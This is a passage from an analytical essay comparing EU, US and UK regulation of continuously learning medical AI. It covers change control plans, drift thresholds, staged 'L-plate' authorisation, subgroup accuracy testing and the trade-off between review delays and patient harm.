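Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn: changes are not considered substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan, although the Act gives much less detail about what the description should include.

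Ferrario and Hatherley see these rules as a test of whether an updated system is still legally the same system. Many updates that alter a system's outputs would pass this test, including some that make it less accurate for a subgroup. The test does not address whether clinicians learn about such an update.

Under Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, providers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that "possibly biased outputs" influence the system's future inputs. The FDA's change control guidance has no obvious equivalent. The EU rule clearly covers a model that wrongly predicts death, leads doctors to withhold treatment, and then learns from the deaths that follow.

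It is less clear whether the rule covers feedback from accurate warnings. In the earlier glucose example, the original warnings weren't biased, but retraining on their results made the next version worse. A regulator who wanted to protect patients would read the rule as covering both cases. The provider would then at least have to record each warning and the response to it. Withholding some warnings at random would give cleaner data, but it would be odd to read a safety rule as requiring that.

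Most AI medical devices that need an outside assessment under European device law will count as high-risk under the AI Act. The high-risk requirements were due to apply to them in August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives the new date as 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, including medical devices. Until then, makers must follow the existing Medical Device Regulation, which has rules on significant changes but no special procedure for systems that learn. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk requirements would not apply directly, so the duties could change again before they start.

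Under Article 111 of the EU AI Act, a system already on the market when the requirements begin is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. A manufacturer could therefore avoid the new duties by leaving an old model unchanged, even if retraining would help patients.

### Drift and staged authorisation in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom is still deciding what to require. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the views of an expert group convened by the British device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The paper focuses on drift, which it defines broadly to include changes in the patients, the outcome, and the relationship between the two.

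Regulators need more than rules about model updates, because a system's results can change even when the model does not. After a software update to mammography machines, an unchanged AI system for breast cancer screening recalled three times as many women for further tests.

The expert group recommends judging drift by its speed, size, cause and impact. The manufacturer would set a warning threshold and a higher action threshold in advance. Slow, small drift might need only closer monitoring, while sudden, large drift in a system that diagnoses patients could justify suspending it.

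Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that the size of the drift could be measured by the number of patients whose care would differ because of altered predictions, rather than by a change in AUC. This is close to a count of prediction flips, and it is useful because AUC can miss such changes. They also stress that drift can affect only certain subgroups, and that it may then raise questions under equality and data protection law even if the clinical risk is small. They don't propose numerical limits, which they think should depend on the clinical context.

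A broader review followed, with a call for evidence that closed in February 2026. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of the 761 respondents disagreed that the current rules were sufficient. The respondents were not a random sample, so the figure shows dissatisfaction among interested parties rather than the country as a whole.

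The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, its central conclusion is that regulation should cover a product's whole life, because present rules mostly suit products that can be assessed at one point in time. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*, the Commission also wants continuous monitoring in real use, public access to safety information and tougher powers to protect patients.

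Its most distinctive idea is staged authorisation, which Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares to the plates on learner drivers' cars in Britain. The idea is similar to Anthony Weiss's proposal to supervise an adaptive system like a trainee doctor, and to the competence assessments in the FDA's discussion paper. If regulators adopt staged authorisation, they will have to decide whether a system keeps its full authorisation after an update, because a retrained model may make mistakes that its predecessor didn't.

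The government has not yet responded to the recommendations. The Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, has asked for greater clarity about when AI activities count as research (HRA, 2026).

### Objectives, groups and averages

The three jurisdictions differ in how directly they address the conflict between average performance and individual care.

| Question | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
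|---|---|---|---|
| Must the maker state the learning objective? | No clear separate duty, though a change control plan may reveal it | Yes, in technical documents for assessors and authorities | No AI-specific duty in device law |
| Does a changed objective require a new review? | If the change falls outside the plan and alters the intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | If the provider did not foresee it and it affects compliance or the intended purpose | No separate rule for objectives |
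| Must the maker give results for subgroups? | The FDA recommends representative data | Yes, for the groups on which the system is meant for use | The MHRA's expert group recommends considering them |

(The European column describes the AI Act's requirements, which don't yet apply to medical devices.)

The EU has the most explicit rule on objectives. Annex IV of its AI Act requires technical documentation to describe what the system "is designed to optimise for". For example, a provider would have to disclose that a model predicts cost instead of illness. But the documentation is for assessors and authorities, so a doctor might never see it.

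US FDA guidance defines AI as working towards "human-defined objectives". According to an article in the National Law Review, this means that the agency reviews the objectives that will guide a system's later changes. But the article uses "objectives" and "algorithms" interchangeably, so it is weak evidence that a maker must disclose what its system is trained to minimise.

In both places, a changed objective does not automatically make a product a new device, and regulators notice the change mainly when it affects the product's purpose or measured performance. If the glucose model's maker switches from counting every recorded week equally to counting every child equally, the intended use is still to warn of high-risk weeks. The new version may also pass every test in the plan, so the maker might not need another review. If the maker instead changes the target from high glucose to hospital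 visits, it will probably have to change what it claims the product does, which would bring the update back to the regulator.

This can hide harm to a few patients. Under the American standard for premarket approval, a device counts as effective if it gives clinically significant results "in a significant portion of the target population". That is reasonable, since no treatment works for everyone, but the standard doesn't require a benefit for each group.

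Recommending representative data doesn't solve the problem either. The update described earlier raised overall accuracy from 85% to 87% but lowered it from 85% to 80% for the one patient in ten with kidney disease. If the plan requires only 85% accuracy overall, the update would pass even on perfectly representative data, because patients with kidney disease would make up only 10% of the test.

One remedy is to add a pass mark for each group, such as a measured accuracy of at least 83%. The table shows how often that rule would lead to the wrong decision about one group.

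| Patients from the group in the test | Harmless update fails (true accuracy 85%) | Harmful update passes (true accuracy 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 1% |

A representative test of 1,000 patients would contain about 100 with kidney disease, so the rule would be wrong about one time in four. If the maker checked ten separate groups of that size, a harmless update would fail in at least one of them 93% of the time.

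The maker can avoid most of these errors by testing the system on more patients from small groups than a representative sample would contain, and reporting each group's results separately. The European rules support this approach by requiring the technical documentation to give accuracy for specific groups as well as overall, but they don't settle which groups to choose.

Small losses can also accumulate. If a plan allows each version to be one percentage point less accurate for a group than the previous version, eight updates could lower that group's accuracy by eight points without breaking the rule. A plan should therefore compare each version with the authorised version as well as the previous one.

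### Products outside the rules

Many adaptive systems never reach a device regulator. In the United States, software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle generally falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. A company whose app uses reinforcement learning to prompt people to walk more could change the app's reward every week without telling the FDA. If the company advertised the same app as a treatment for high blood pressure, the app would probably become a device. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) also warns that one marketing claim can change a product's legal status even if the technology stays the same.

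Some software that advises clinicians is also exempt, and the FDA issued new guidance on this in January 2026. The exemption covers only advice to professionals, so a warning sent to a child's parents doesn't qualify. The law also requires that clinicians be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation. A simple risk score for doctors might qualify, but it could lose its exemption if an update replaced it with a neural network they can't check.

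Software that ranks patients for a care programme may also fall outside device rules, because its makers can present it as a tool for managing services rather than for diagnosis or treatment. The cost-based software that Obermeyer and colleagues examined ranked patients for such a programme, so one of the best-documented harms from a badly chosen target arose in an area those rules may not cover.

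The regulatory status of models that hospitals build for their own patients is unsettled. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should create a specific framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He thinks these models should be regulated, but not under the same rules as commercial devices. Three experts who spoke to RAPS for *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the plan.

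European device law exempts hospitals from many requirements for devices they make and use themselves. One condition is that the hospital doesn't transfer the device to another legal entity. Another is that no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs as well. These conditions favour local models and make it harder for small hospitals to share a pooled model, although they often have the most to gain from pooling.

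An exemption is easier to defend for a walking app than for a hospital's sepsis alarm. A bad prompt from the app usually does little harm, and the user can delete the app. A patient in intensive care can't opt out of the alarm and may not know that the hospital recently retrained it.

### The cost of stricter rules

The argument against stricter rules is that delay also harms patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that a badly calibrated framework could delay access to beneficial tools, discourage investment and help foreign competitors. The Chamber represents device makers among other businesses, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but its point about delay is still correct, as an example with invented numbers shows.

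Suppose nine out of ten updates to a glucose monitor would each prevent 500 missed lows a year, and the tenth would cause 1,000 extra. A review that takes five months and catches every bad update has an expected cost, per update, of

0.9 × 500 × 5/12 = 188 missed lows

Without the review, a bad update continues to cause harm until somebody notices. If that takes three months, the expected cost is

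0.1 × 1,000 × 3/12 = 25 missed lows

On these figures, the review does more harm than good unless bad updates would otherwise go unnoticed for nearly two years.

But the calculation adds up all the missed lows, so it is itself a population-level objective. It counts 25 missed lows spread over all the children the same as 25 among a few children with the same rare illness. Harm to a small group also takes longer to notice, because the group's results barely affect the average. The argument for speed is therefore strongest for updates that perform well in every group large enough to test, and weakest for those that improve the average but worsen results for an identifiable group.

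Requiring every group to pass would go too far, since the earlier figures suggest it would block most harmless updates. Regulators could instead require makers to publish each group's result with its margin of error, continue testing as more patients accumulate, and keep the old version available for any group that clearly does worse. This would take far less time than reviewing every update from the beginning. Makers would have to maintain two versions for a while, but that is reasonable if the alternative is knowingly giving some patients worse care.

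Such rules would still need people to enforce them. Rotalinti and colleagues note that regulators usually rely on makers' monitoring and on audits rather than continuously monitoring devices themselves. A BMJ editorial, *Regulating AI in healthcare*, doubts whether British regulatory capacity can keep pace as the health service moves from small pilots to widespread use. Requiring makers to submit more results will do little for patients if the regulator has too few staff to read them. Publishing the results would at least let hospitals and outside researchers check them.
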